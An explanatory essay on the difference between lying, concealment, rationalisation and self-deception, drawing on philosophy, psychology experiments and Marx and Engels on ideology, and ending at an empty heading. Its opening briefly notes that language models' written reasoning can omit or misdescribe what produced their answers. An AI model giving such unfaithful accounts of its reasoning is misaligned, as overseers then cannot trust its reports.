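# Self-deception and deliberate lying: when do a reasoner's stated reasons reflect its actual motives?

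## What is the difference between deceiving oneself and lying?

People sometimes give reasons for their actions and beliefs that are not the ones that moved them. One explanation is lying, in which the speaker says something he believes to be false. Another is self-deception, in which a desire or an emotion leads the speaker to believe something his evidence does not support, and he reports that belief sincerely. Philosophers have argued for decades about how self-deception is possible. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels built a related idea into their theory of ideology, psychoanalysts described another that they called rationalisation, and experimental psychologists have tried to tell self-deceivers from liars in the laboratory. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, often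 write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can omit or misdescribe what produced the answer.

A lie and a piece of self-deception can look exactly alike to an observer, because the words are the same and the speaker often benefits in the same way. An invented example helps to show the difference.

### One recommendation, four advisers

A financial adviser earns a commission whenever a client buys fund A. A client asks him where to put her savings. He recommends fund A, citing its low fees, its steady returns over ten years, and a mix of shares and bonds that suits someone her age. Suppose he would have recommended fund B without the commission. To tell whether he is lying or deceiving himself, the client would need to know whether he thinks fund A would serve her well, whether he believes he recommended it for the reasons he gave, and whether he actually did.

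There are at least four possible combinations of answers. A liar thinks fund A is a poor choice for her and knows that he is recommending it for the money. A concealer thinks fund A is a good choice for her, but he thinks fund B is about as good and knows that the commission led him to recommend A. He talks only about fees and returns.

Rationalisation here means producing acceptable reasons for a conclusion or act that something else caused, usually while believing those reasons. For example, a rationalising adviser chose fund A because of the commission, before he had considered the fees. He thought of his reasons later, when he had to explain the choice to his client, and he now believes they caused it. If the client asked him under oath why he chose fund A, he would sincerely answer that it was because of the fees.

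Another adviser really did compare the fees, then the returns, then the mix of assets, and each comparison moved him a little further towards fund A. If he wrote down every step, the record would be correct. But he wanted fund A to win, and without his noticing, this affected how he made the comparisons. He looked up the figures on which fund A did well, treated its one bad year as a fluke and fund B's as a warning, and stopped looking once fund A was ahead. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which wanting a conclusion affects which evidence someone looks for and how they weigh it.

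| Adviser | Does he believe in fund A? | Does he believe his stated reasons moved him? | Did they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | No | No | No |
| Concealer | Yes | No | No |
| Rationaliser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motivated reasoner | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the commission steered him to them |

The concealer and the rationaliser hold the same view of the fund and may use the same words. They differ only in what they believe about themselves. The motivated reasoner is harder to classify, because even a client who could read his mind step by step would find nothing in his account to correct. She would have to ask whether he would have reached the same conclusion if no commission were on offer.

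The word "reason" can also mean either a fact that supports a choice or the motive behind it. Low fees may be a good reason to buy fund A even if they played no part in the adviser's choice. By checking the fees, the client learns whether the advice is sound, but not why the adviser gave it.

### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Most modern discussion of lying starts from a definition that goes back to Augustine. In the version given in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of Andreas Stokke's *Lying and Insincerity*, a person lies if he tells someone something he believes to be false, intending to deceive the hearer into believing it.

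Some philosophers add that the proposition must actually be false. Stokke disagrees. In his example, a politician called Tony tells the public that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, although intelligence reports have convinced him that it has none. The weapons turn out to exist, but Stokke thinks Tony still lied. On a similar case, Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, leans towards the view that a speaker who asserts a truth while believing it false is insincere and has tried to lie, but has failed. If fund A turned out, to the lying adviser's surprise, to be the best on the market, Stokke would say he had lied and Eriksson would say he had only tried to. They would agree about his state of mind, which is what distinguishes him from a self-deceiver.

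Philosophers disagree more about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. In one of Francis Ford Coppola's *Godfather* films, a witness named Pentangeli tells a United States Senate committee that he never knew any godfather, although he has already stated in writing that he knew the Mafia boss Corleone. Everyone in the room knows that this is false, and he knows that they know. Philosophers call such a statement a bald-faced lie. If it is a lie, a person can lie without intending to deceive anyone. Stokke accepts this and replaces the intention to deceive with the weaker condition that the speaker proposes to make the proposition common ground, meaning something the parties accept for the purposes of the exchange whether or not they believe it. Marsili (2017), in *You don't say!*, also argues that a lie need not aim to deceive, and Krstić (2021) counts Aquinas among those who think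 asserting what one believes false is enough for lying.

Defenders of the traditional definition can reply that bald-faced lies are lies only in a loose sense. Stokke's reviewer instead doubts that Pentangeli's denial is wholly free of an intention to deceive, because it might make people wonder whether his earlier statement was sincere. That doesn't seem to follow, since an utterance can raise doubts the speaker didn't intend. The dispute hardly affects the case of the adviser, who certainly wants his client to believe him. Both sides agree that a liar must believe his assertion is false. The rationaliser doesn't believe his reasons are false, so he isn't lying when he gives them, however convenient they are.

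Deception and lying overlap, but a person can deceive without lying, and a lie may fool nobody. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) gives two conditions that people usually set for deception: the communicator believes the contrary of what he communicates, and he intends to cause a false belief. He can do this with a true sentence. Saint Athanasius was rowing on a river when pursuers who did not recognise him asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed on. The film producer Samuel Bronston, asked whether he had a Swiss bank account, replied that his company had had one in Zürich for six months. Stokke counts such answers as misleading but not as lies, because the falsehood is in what the hearer infers.

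Keeping silent about the commission is not a lie either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, nobody can lie by omission, because a lie needs a statement. So the concealer who lists only the real merits of fund A has not lied, though he deceives his client if he means her to infer that he has nothing to gain. If she asks "Is that why you picked it?" and he says yes, he lies about his motive, even if everything he has said about the fund is true.

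If deception requires both of Van Leeuwen's conditions, a man who deceives himself would have to disbelieve what he gets himself to believe. Theories of self-deception differ mainly in how they avoid this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description that leaves the puzzle open. On this description, a self-deceiver is someone who, because of some motivation or emotion, seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite evidence to the contrary, and who may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. "Unwarranted" is a better word than "false", since a belief formed this way can be true by luck.

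Motive separates self-deception from an honest mistake. Van Leeuwen imagines a politician, Jeff, who attacks an opponent by saying the opponent's measures will damage the public schools, when they would probably help. Jeff may have read a credible report that misinformed him. He may know the truth and be lying. Or he may have come to believe the charge because he wanted something to attack his opponent with. An adviser can deceive himself in the same way about the fund, about himself, or about both. If fund A does suit the client, the rationaliser is right about the fund and wrong only about why he recommended it.

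### The speaker who does not care

An adviser may also have no opinion of fund A. He never looked into it, and he says whatever will close the sale, whether or not it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk "bullshit". In *On Bullshit* (2005), he argued that nobody can lie unless he thinks he knows the truth, so a liar is responding to the truth and to that extent respects it. The bullshitter is "neither on the side of the true nor on the side of the false". He pays attention to the facts only so far as they help him get away with what he says. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this attitude alethic indifference, from the Greek word for truth.

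In his book, Stokke refines the idea. He thinks bullshitting fundamentally involves a lack of concern for the question under discussion, so a speaker can take care to say only true things and still be bullshitting. For example, an adviser might recite correct facts about fund A that have no bearing on the client's needs. Stokke also grants, as Frankfurt did in later writings, that a person can lie and bullshit at the same time.

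The client's first question, whether the adviser believes the recommendation, has no yes or no answer if the adviser is a bullshitter. Neither the bullshitter nor the self-deceiver has tested the claim properly. But the self-deceiver has something like a conviction to defend, and Van Leeuwen points out that he holds it in accordance with some of his evidence, usually a small and agreeable part. If he saw bad figures for fund A, he would try to explain them away. The bullshitter wouldn't need to, because he can recommend another fund.

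### Is a self-deceived speaker sincere?

Philosophers have not settled what sincerity is, and whether a self-deceived speaker, such as a rationaliser, counts as sincere depends on the answer.

According to Eriksson, the most common account of sincerity among philosophers is John Searle's from 1969, on which an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker has the belief it expresses. The same holds for other states of mind that speech expresses, such as gratitude or regret. Eriksson gives two counterexamples. Michael mistakenly believes that he likes cherries and, when asked, says "Cherries, yummy." On Searle's account he is not sincere, because he lacks the liking his words express, yet he is doing his best to present himself as he takes himself to be. Sara likes vanilla ice cream but believes that she does not. She wants to get into an ice-cream factory to stop production, and she tells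 the guards that she loves vanilla ice cream because they admit only people who do. On Searle's account she is sincere, although she is trying to mislead the guards about herself.

In response to such cases, *Sincerity and Expressivism* (Ridge 2006) proposes instead that a speech act is sincere if the speaker believes she has the state of mind that she believes it expresses. D. H. Mellor had earlier proposed a similar test for assertion, that sincere speakers say what they believe they believe. Under Ridge's test, Michael now counts as sincere and Sara as insincere.

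Searle's test and Ridge's give the same result for most speakers. They differ when someone is wrong about his own mind, as a self-deceiver may be. Suppose the adviser has seen figures that show fund A to be a bad investment but has convinced himself to discount them. On some theories of self-deception, he really does believe that the fund is good, though the belief is badly supported, so he is sincere by both tests. Van Leeuwen also describes Eric Funkhouser's view, on which a self-deceiver only believes that she has the belief. If Funkhouser is right, the adviser is sincere by Ridge's test but not by Searle's. Classifying him therefore requires first deciding what self-deception is.

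Stokke avoids much of this difficulty by considering only the conscious mind. On his account, which he calls shallow insincerity, a speaker is insincere if what he says goes against his conscious beliefs, whatever he may believe unconsciously. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes the underlying idea to be that a speaker is responsible only for his conscious motives and explicit beliefs, since he may be unaware of his deep beliefs and ultimate reasons. On Stokke's account, an adviser who consciously thinks well of fund A is not insincere when he recommends it.

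Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues that unconscious beliefs can determine whether a speaker is sincere. In his example, a rich man choosing a birthday present for a friend named Peg tells his assistant, "A golden bathtub would be nice." The man thinks he is only floating an idea, and he would be ashamed to hold such an opinion, but he firmly believes, without admitting it to himself, that Peg should have the bathtub. An assistant who came back with a gold chaise longue would have misunderstood him. Unnsteinsson concludes that the unadmitted belief determines what the man meant and, in the same way, whether he was sincere. This argument relies on the premise that a sincere assertion requires belief. Unnsteinsson describes that premise as close to a consensus, but this overstates the agreement, since one of the works he cites for it, Ridge's, rejects it.

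The argument also has a narrow range, as Unnsteinsson stresses. It works only where the speaker's words fit both the attitude he admits to and the one he hides from himself. It could apply to an adviser who says that fund A "might be worth a look" without admitting to himself that he is pushing it on the client, but it does not apply to one who flatly asserts that the fund is good and, deep down, believes the opposite.

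Eriksson's own proposal is more demanding than Ridge's. It sets four conditions for sincerity as a communicative virtue. Speakers must believe they have the state of mind they express, want the hearer to learn of it from their words, not want the hearer to infer another state they think they lack, and have proper justification for expressing it. The third condition excludes Athanasius. The fourth comes from the case of David, a sex addict who promises his wife yet again that he will be faithful. He believes he intends to be, but by now he should know better. An adviser who has never asked himself whether his commissions sway him, and who assures a client that only the fees counted, seems much like David. On this account, he could fall short of sincerity without knowingly saying anything false.

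Eriksson concludes that there is no one correct conception of sincerity. Different conceptions suit different tasks, much as "meaning" can refer to what a word means or to what a speaker means by it. Someone who wants to learn from an assertion what the speaker actually believes has good reason to adopt Searle's conception. To judge whether a person is being honest, it makes more sense to ask whether his words match what he thinks he believes. This is the ordinary sense of "sincerity", and it counts the rationaliser as sincere but not the liar.

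### Sincere and still wrong about the cause

An account of one's reasons is faithful, as distinct from sincere, if it matches the factors that actually produced the conclusion. The rationaliser sincerely says that he based his decision on the fees, but his account is unfaithful because the commission actually determined it. The motivated reasoner's account contains nothing false, but it is only partly faithful because it omits the factor that led him to those reasons rather than others.

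A stricter notion of sincerity would not ensure that stated reasons match actual motives. Unlike Michael, the rationaliser believes what he says, both that fund A is good and that the fees moved him, so he satisfies Searle's condition as well as Ridge's. Even Eriksson's demand for justification would not rule him out, because a person can have decent grounds for a belief about his own motives and still be mistaken. Moran (2005), in *Problems of sincerity*, rejects the common assumption that sincerity matters to hearers because it offers a fallible guarantee of access to what the speaker believes. Even if sincerity did guarantee such access, and never failed, the client would still not know why the adviser chose fund A. She would know only what he believes about why he chose it.

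An account can also be faithful but insincere. An adviser with a low opinion of himself might be convinced that he picked fund A for the commission, but tell the client, as a cover story, that he picked it for the fees. If he did in fact pick it for the fees, his account is faithful, but he is insincere because he doesn't believe it.

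## Does a self-deceiver know the truth?

Theories of self-deception differ on what the adviser believes once he has persuaded himself to dismiss the bad figures for fund A. If part of him still knows the fund is bad, he resembles a liar who has also fooled himself; otherwise, he is closer to someone who has made a mistake. Much of the disagreement comes from treating self-deception as ordinary deception in which one person is both deceiver and deceived.

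### Two paradoxes

Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, traces the trouble to two familiar assumptions, that a deceiver disbelieves what he gets his victim to believe and that he deceives him intentionally. The first assumption produces the static paradox. As deceiver, the adviser must believe that the fund is bad, and as victim he must believe that it is good, but it is hard to see how he could believe both at once. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, point out that it is contradictory to say that the adviser both believes and does not believe that the fund is good, but not to say that he believes it is good and also believes it is bad. He might hold both beliefs without ever putting them together.

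The second assumption produces the dynamic paradox, which concerns the plan to deceive oneself. If the adviser deceives himself intentionally, he presumably knows that he is doing it. But a client who knew that someone was giving her misleading figures would not be fooled by them, and the adviser should find it no easier to fool himself.

A few philosophers conclude that self-deception is impossible. According to Baghramian and Nicholson, Mary Haight suggests that supposed self-deceivers are really deceiving other people, which would make the adviser an ordinary deceiver. Most philosophers think this view gives up too quickly on a notion that seems to explain much behaviour.

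Both paradoxes disappear if a person sets up the deception at one time and falls for it later. In one of Mele's examples, a forgetful prankster called Ike writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing that he was not. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it, so he is sincere when he repeats the claim. However, most self-deception is not like this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a philosopher persuades herself that her article is excellent while she is reading the accurate criticisms in a rejection letter, so she has had no time to forget anything.

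### Davidson's divided mind

Donald Davidson's account keeps both the intention and the contradictory beliefs, and Baghramian and Nicholson set it out in three steps. First, the adviser's evidence leads him to believe that the fund is probably bad. That belief then moves him to do something intentionally, such as looking for favourable reviews, to make himself believe the opposite. Finally, the unwelcome belief remains alongside the new one and helps to sustain it. Davidson keeps the unwelcome belief because without it the adviser would have nothing to avoid.

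Davidson explains how this is possible by proposing a boundary in the mind. On one side is the unwelcome belief, along with the rule that one should believe whatever all the evidence best supports. The adviser can then believe that the fund is bad and also believe that it is good, without combining the two beliefs.

Commentators disagree about how deeply Davidson divides the mind. Van Leeuwen reads him as following Freud, with one part of the mind deceiving another. The deceiving part would then need its own goal and beliefs, a way to pass information to the rest of the mind, and knowledge of what the rest already knew. Mark Johnston objected that this makes the self-deceiver the victim of something like multiple personality. The view also risks a regress, because a part that can deceive might itself be capable of self-deception and so need parts of its own. Sartre raised a related objection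 to Freud. Baghramian and Nicholson read Davidson as separating beliefs rather than agents. This reading fits his three steps better, since one person carries out all of them, but it leaves open what keeps the beliefs separate.

Davidson's self-deceiver closely resembles a liar. He believes that the fund is bad and has deliberately tried to make himself believe the opposite. When he tells a client that the fund is good, he asserts something he believes to be false, which is central to lying. But he also believes it to be true, and he is aware only of this second belief. A definition of lying based only on belief would count him as both lying and speaking sincerely. To avoid that result, the definition has to count only conscious beliefs, as Stokke's account of insincerity does.

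### Mele's account without a plan

Mele rejects both assumptions behind the paradoxes. In one ordinary sense, to deceive someone is just to cause them to believe something false. Mele once mistakenly told his son that the boy's keys were on Mele's desk. He deceived his son in this sense, but he didn't intend to, and he believed what he said.

Mele then argues that a desire can produce a false belief without any plan or hidden knowledge. He relies partly on an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. In it, 75 women and 86 men read an article warning women that caffeine could cause a breast disease associated in its advanced stages with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the connection less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When the article described milder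 hazards, the heavy-consuming women were no more sceptical than the others. The women who doubted the more threatening article may have looked harder for flaws in it, or read it less carefully. Neither explanation requires that they first believed the article and then hid this from themselves.

Mele offers a set of conditions that are together sufficient for self-deception. Van Leeuwen gives the first four, and the Stanford Encyclopedia adds two from Mele's later work. Applied to the adviser, they are:

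1. His belief that the fund is good is false.
2. A motive biases how he treats the relevant evidence.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence he has supports the opposite belief better.
5. He consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the fund is bad.
6. He reaches his belief by reflective, critical reasoning, and he is wrong to think that this reasoning was properly directed.

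Mele includes the first condition only because of what the word "deceived" means. He does not think the fourth is necessary, because someone who searches selectively can end up with evidence that really does favour his conclusion, as happened to the motivated reasoner who stopped looking once fund A was ahead.

Mele added the sixth condition to answer an objection by the philosopher Richard Holton. A person might meet the first four conditions and readily admit that she ignores evidence against a belief she cherishes. Holton would call her wilfully ignorant, but not self-deceived, because she makes no mistake about herself. The sixth condition requires such a mistake, so the adviser counts as self-deceived only if he misjudges what was directing his reasoning.

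People often want something to be true without coming to believe it. José Bermúdez argues that an intention would explain why desire leads to self-deception in some cases and not in others. Mele instead explains the difference by arguing that people who test a belief try above all to avoid the mistakes that would harm them most. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with Josh, who loves a particular chocolate and hopes that its producer does not exploit farmers. If he wrongly decided that it did, he would give up his greatest pleasure for nothing, while the opposite mistake would do him little harm, so he needs much more evidence to believe the bad news than the good. But if Josh worked for a fair-trade organisation, wrongly believing that the producer treated farmers fairly could ruin his credibility, so he would take the bad news more seriously even though he wanted it to be false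 just as much.

The same idea applies to people who deceive themselves into believing something they do not want to be true. A jealous husband may come to believe on thin evidence that his wife is unfaithful, because he most fears the humiliation of trusting her wrongly. Bermúdez replies that people do not always deceive themselves, even when the consequences favour it. That is true, but explaining self-deception by intention leaves the same gap, since something must still explain why a person forms the intention on one occasion and not on another.

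Robert Audi and other critics think Mele leaves out a tension typical of self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology. She never looks at her test results, and she ignores an email from her teacher about her performance because she dreads opening it. Mele replies that she need not know she is failing, since a suspicion would be enough to explain all this, which is why he added the fifth condition. His reply works in Ellen's case, because people avoid bad news that they merely fear.

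If Mele is right, the adviser is far from lying, because he says what he thinks and has no hidden belief that the fund is bad. He would come closer to lying if he exaggerated his confidence, for example by telling the client that the fund could not disappoint her when he thought there was a significant chance it would.

### Avowing and pretending

Audi instead resolves the static paradox by denying that the self-deceiver holds the comforting belief. On his view, the self-deceiver unconsciously knows the truth and only avows the comforting claim. This means that he is disposed to say it sincerely, though the avowal has little effect on the rest of his behaviour. Tamar Gendler says that the self-deceiver is engaged in a kind of pretence. He imagines that things are as he would like them to be, and the imagining can feel like belief and guide much of what he does. Gendler does not count it as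 belief because it does not aim at the truth as belief does.

Both views explain how Ellen knows which email to leave unopened. Gendler's also makes the dynamic paradox easier to resolve, because a person can deliberately imagine something without tricking himself into believing it. But Van Leeuwen describes a businesswoman who deceives herself about her failing company and takes out a loan because she expects profits. The loan is hard to explain if she merely says or imagines that profits are coming.

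Some critics add that people who know the truth and pretend otherwise are not deceived, but may be escaping from an unpleasant thought. Audi and Gendler reply that Mele's self-deceivers, who hold the false belief wholeheartedly, are deluded, not self-deceived. This part of the dispute is partly about which cases count as self-deception. The word could cover both people who misread the evidence and people who avoid what they already know.

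Audi's self-deceiver has only one belief about the fund, that it is bad, and like a liar he says the opposite. He is not a liar in the ordinary sense because he is unaware of this belief and means what he says. Gendler's self-deceiver is like an actor so absorbed in a part that he no longer notices he is playing it. If he noticed and kept assuring clients that the fund was good, he would be lying to them.

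### Voices and skin responses

The psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to show in the laboratory that people can hold contradictory beliefs. Their 1979 paper, *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, set four criteria: a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs, holds them at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. Robert Trivers adopted the same definition in his evolutionary theory of self-deception.

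Many people dislike hearing recordings of their own voice. Gur and Sackeim played voices to 60 undergraduates and asked them to identify the speakers. The researchers later told Radiolab (2014) that they also recorded sweating, heart rate and blood pressure. When participants failed to recognise their own voice, their skin response often suggested that they had detected it. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these participants believed both that the voice was theirs and that it was not. In a second experiment, also with 60 undergraduates, they first had participants experience success or failure. Those who had failed misidentified their own voices more often, while those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's. This supports the idea that a motive affected the errors.

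A participant's skin response to a voice does not show that the participant held two beliefs, because it might mean only that the voice was familiar. Mele objects that the body may react to a familiar sound before the person forms any belief about it. He also points out that Douglas and Gibbins found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances.

In a reply to Mele, Sackeim and Gur complained that he seemed to accept only what people say as evidence of what they believe. This would make their theory impossible to test, since nobody can report an unconscious belief. They added that investigators use bodily signs to detect lies. The complaint has some merit, but a researcher running a lie-detection experiment can find out independently what the suspect knows and check the readings against it, whereas in the voice experiment the readings were the only evidence that the second belief existed.

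Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe a test of a man who had lost awareness of the left side of his visual field after a stroke. He had to say whether a target was present. When there was none, he answered slowly and hesitantly, but when one appeared on the left, he denied it very quickly. They infer that he had noticed the target, although he denied it was there, and realised that there was no point in searching elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than sweating, because he denied these targets as quickly as he found targets on the right. But his condition came from brain damage, so the case does not show that a desire can have this effect in healthy people.

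Researchers still use skin responses to study self-deception. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception*, participants sweated most when they actively deceived, least when they told the truth, and an intermediate amount when they were unsure how well they had performed. The researchers interpret the intermediate response as a trace of unconscious deception, but it could also come from the mild stress of not knowing whether one's answer is true.

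### Cold water and healthy hearts

The best-known experiment on the question measures behavior rather than bodily signs. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. They then told the students, falsely, that there are two types of heart and that people with the worse type die younger. Some students heard that people with healthy hearts tolerate cold water longer after exercise, and the others heard the opposite. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, each student put an arm back into the water.

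Most students changed how long they held out in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, although doing so could not make their hearts any healthier. PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023) reports that 29 students denied trying to do this and 9 admitted it. About 60 per cent of the deniers concluded that they had healthy hearts, compared with about 20 per cent of those who admitted trying. We would expect this difference if the deniers believed their denials, because a result is less reassuring to someone who knows they rigged it. However, the comparison is weak, because 20 per cent of nine people is about two. A student who was embarrassed to admit cheating could also have lied when answering both questions.

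Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to change their tolerance, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that most of the denials were sincere but sees no need for the second belief. He compares the students with Ann, who wants her parents' love and thinks they would love her if she were a successful lawyer. This leads her to enrol in law school, although she believes she is going only because the law interests her. A motive can drive an action without the person believing, at any level, that it does. To be motivated in this way, the students needed only to want a healthy heart and to believe that a change in tolerance was a sign of one.

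Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think motivation alone is not enough to explain this. They argue that for a student's tolerance to shift, something in her must register both how long she would naturally have lasted and how long she is lasting now. It must manufacture evidence, not just misread it. This may overstate what the task requires, since a student who hopes to hold out longer could find the pain a little more bearable without keeping track of when she would otherwise have stopped.

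Their own model treats the behaviour as a signal that a person sends to herself. If x is the number of seconds she keeps her arm in the water and θ is her true sensitivity to cold, which she cannot observe directly, the total value of her choice is

V(x, θ) = u(x, θ) + λ Σ v(θ′) p(θ′ | x)

Here u is the discomfort or satisfaction of the choice itself. The sum runs over every possible sensitivity θ′, and each term multiplies how glad she would be to learn that she had that sensitivity, v(θ′), by the probability she assigns to it after seeing that she lasted x seconds. λ is the weight she gives to good news. Only the discomfort matters if λ is zero. If λ is large, she may endure more pain for the sake of the news, but she will gain less comfort from it if she realises why she held out.

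The model distinguishes a person's deep belief, which drives what she does and says, from the belief she states and the belief that determines how she feels afterwards. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec apply it to a doctoral student who announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year, although she had nothing to show after some six years. When a friend laughed, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. Her announcement may have convinced her. Or she may have known she was not on track to finish and felt compelled to say it anyway, which would make her much closer to a liar, though she may have been trying to reassure only herself.

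Later experiments suggest that a self-deceiver may partly know the truth. Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Effort denial in self-deception*, found that women changed their tolerance of pain in the direction linked to good skin in the future, but judged their own effort in a way that implied the opposite. The researchers propose that people are unsure how much of what they do is deliberate, and become more confident in whichever answer suits them. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, argue from experiments with a dot-tracking task that people can deceive themselves this way only when the situation is vague enough to allow either answer. If so, a student in Quattrone and Tversky's experiment could have had some idea that she was trying without fully believing it.

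### Is there a strategist in the unconscious?

In 2016, Eric Funkhouser and David Barrett tried to revive the stronger view by arguing that people sometimes unconsciously pursue the goal of misleading themselves, adapting their strategy to circumstances while retaining the truth. They called this robust self-deception. They relied on psychological research that seems to show that unconscious goals guide behaviour flexibly. If that research is sound, Davidson's critics can no longer dismiss a strategic unconscious as something philosophers invented to solve a paradox.

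Paul Doody replied that the evidence does not show unconscious self-deception of this kind. He seems right about the general research on unconscious goals. Even if a person pursues many goals without noticing, one of them need not be to make himself believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2023 revision still describes the research as controversial.

Supporters of the robust view have since turned to self-handicapping, in which people create obstacles to their own success. For example, a student who doubts his ability may stay out late before an exam so that he can blame a poor mark on tiredness. The excuse protects his self-esteem only if he does not realise why he stayed out, so supporters argue that he must keep some knowledge unconscious. This case supports their view better than the cold water case, because the student arranges his excuse in advance. But his doubts may be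 fully conscious, and Mele could treat his motive for staying out as he treats Ann's motive for studying law.

A more recent article, *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, questions the model of interpersonal deception that gave rise to the paradoxes. It proposes a single functional account of deception in nature, deception between people, and self-deception. A harmless fly that looks like a wasp can mislead a bird without intending anything or believing that it is not a wasp. If one account covers both the fly and the adviser, then deception requires neither an intention to deceive nor a hidden belief in the truth, although a particular adviser may still have both.

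## What did Marx and Engels mean by ideology and false consciousness?

A client could discover the adviser's motive from his pay slip. Marx and Engels were interested in motives that are harder to discover, because a whole social class shares them and takes the resulting beliefs for common sense. In their theory of history, how a society produces goods and who owns its land, factories and money shape its law, politics, religion and philosophy. Imagine an English landowner of the early nineteenth century who defends a duty on imported corn. The duty keeps corn prices high, and therefore his rents, but he says, and sincerely believes, that it protects the nation's food supply.

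### Engels's letter to Mehring

In *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter to the historian dated 14 July 1893, ten years after Marx's death, Engels describes ideology as a process that a thinker carries out consciously, but "with a false consciousness". The thinker does not know the motives that really drive him, so he imagines others and takes them for the real ones. If he knew his real motives, Engels adds, the process would not be ideological.

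This makes ignorance of one's own motives a condition of ideology. A landowner who defends the duty for the sake of his rents is an ideologist if he believes that concern for the nation moved him. He resembles the adviser who sincerely says that he chose fund A for its fees. A landowner who knows that he is defending his rents is not an ideologist, whatever he tells the public. He is a liar, or a concealer if he also thinks the duty is good for the country.

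Engels's examples are mostly intellectuals. They inherit their ideas from earlier thinkers, see each idea as a response to other ideas, and assume that thought alone moves history. To them, Luther and Calvin seem to have overcome Catholicism, and Adam Smith the mercantilists, through better arguments. Engels mocks this view by saying that if free trade were simply a truth anyone could have grasped at any time, Richard the Lionheart and Philip Augustus could have introduced it instead of going on crusade, and spared Europe five hundred years of misery. He thought Smith's victory reflected a change in the economy.

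A follower of Smith could correctly describe every argument that persuaded him without ever asking why those arguments persuaded people like him in that century. Like a motivated reasoner, he would leave out what steered him, but that need not have been a wish. Donna Torr's translation of the letter has "motives" where Sidney Hook's version of Engels has "driving forces", which is closer to the German *Triebkräfte*. A change in the economy can drive a thinker by raising certain questions, even if he doesn't wish for any particular answer. Self-deception requires a desire or an emotion, so Engels's definition covers more than self-deception.

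The definition is also Engels's alone. McCarney points out in *The Real World of Ideology* (1980) that Marx never uses the phrase "false consciousness". To find out whether Marx thought of ideology the same way, we have to look at how he described particular people.

### What the parties of 1848 believed about themselves

Marx comes closest to Engels's idea in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte*, his 1852 history of how the French republic founded in 1848 ended in a coup. Two royalist factions dominated the republic's parliament. The Legitimists wanted the Bourbon kings back, and the Orleanists wanted the rival House of Orléans. Each faction tried to make itself and the other believe that loyalty to a dynasty kept them apart. Marx thought that different kinds of property kept them apart, since great landowners had ruled under the Bourbons, and bankers, industrialists and merchants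 under Orléans. He did not deny that old memories, enmities and convictions also tied people to one house or the other. But he thought these sentiments grew out of the way a class lives, and that an individual who acquires them "through tradition and upbringing" may imagine that they are his real motives.

Marx's evidence is what people did when their loyalties conflicted with their interests. In parliament, the two royalist factions put off restoring any king indefinitely and governed together as defenders of property. Marx says the English Tories likewise long imagined that they loved the monarchy, the church and the constitution, until danger forced them to confess that they loved only their rents. The client would apply the same test by asking what the adviser would have recommended without a commission. It is a good test, but Marx applies it loosely. There were two claimants to one throne,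 and neither faction could easily crown its own without the other's help, so sincere royalists might have waited too. Marx also reports that both factions kept plotting for their claimants outside parliament.

Marx is more explicit about sincerity in discussing the petty bourgeoisie, the class of shopkeepers and other small proprietors. He warns against the "narrow-minded notion" that this class deliberately sets out to enforce a selfish interest. He says it believes that the conditions that would free it are the only ones under which society as a whole can be saved. Some of its deputies were far removed from shopkeepers in education and position. Marx says they represented the class because their thinking stopped at the same limits as the shopkeepers' lives, which led them to the same problems and solutions. Such a deputy may have no equivalent of the adviser's commission, since he can hold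 the beliefs that suit a class without belonging to it or gaining anything from them.

These deputies' party, the Montagne, also deceived itself in a more familiar way. Because part of the army had voted for it in 1849, it concluded that the army would revolt for it. On 11 June its leader threatened to defend the constitution by force. Two days later its supporters marched unarmed through Paris, and the government's troops scattered them. Marx says that no party deludes itself more light-mindedly about its situation, yet he also calls its revolutionary threats mere attempts to intimidate. On his account, the party was bluffing when it threatened to use force, but it also wrongly believed that the soldiers would join it.

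Elsewhere in the book, Marx writes of the "self-deceptions" of the French revolutionaries of 1789. They borrowed the costumes and phrases of ancient Rome, and he thinks they needed these illusions to hide from themselves how limited their aims were. They were clearing the way for a society absorbed in making money, and could not have kept up the necessary passion if they had seen it that way. Cromwell's followers had earlier used the Old Testament for the same purpose, and the English dropped it once they had what they wanted.

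### From believers to apologists

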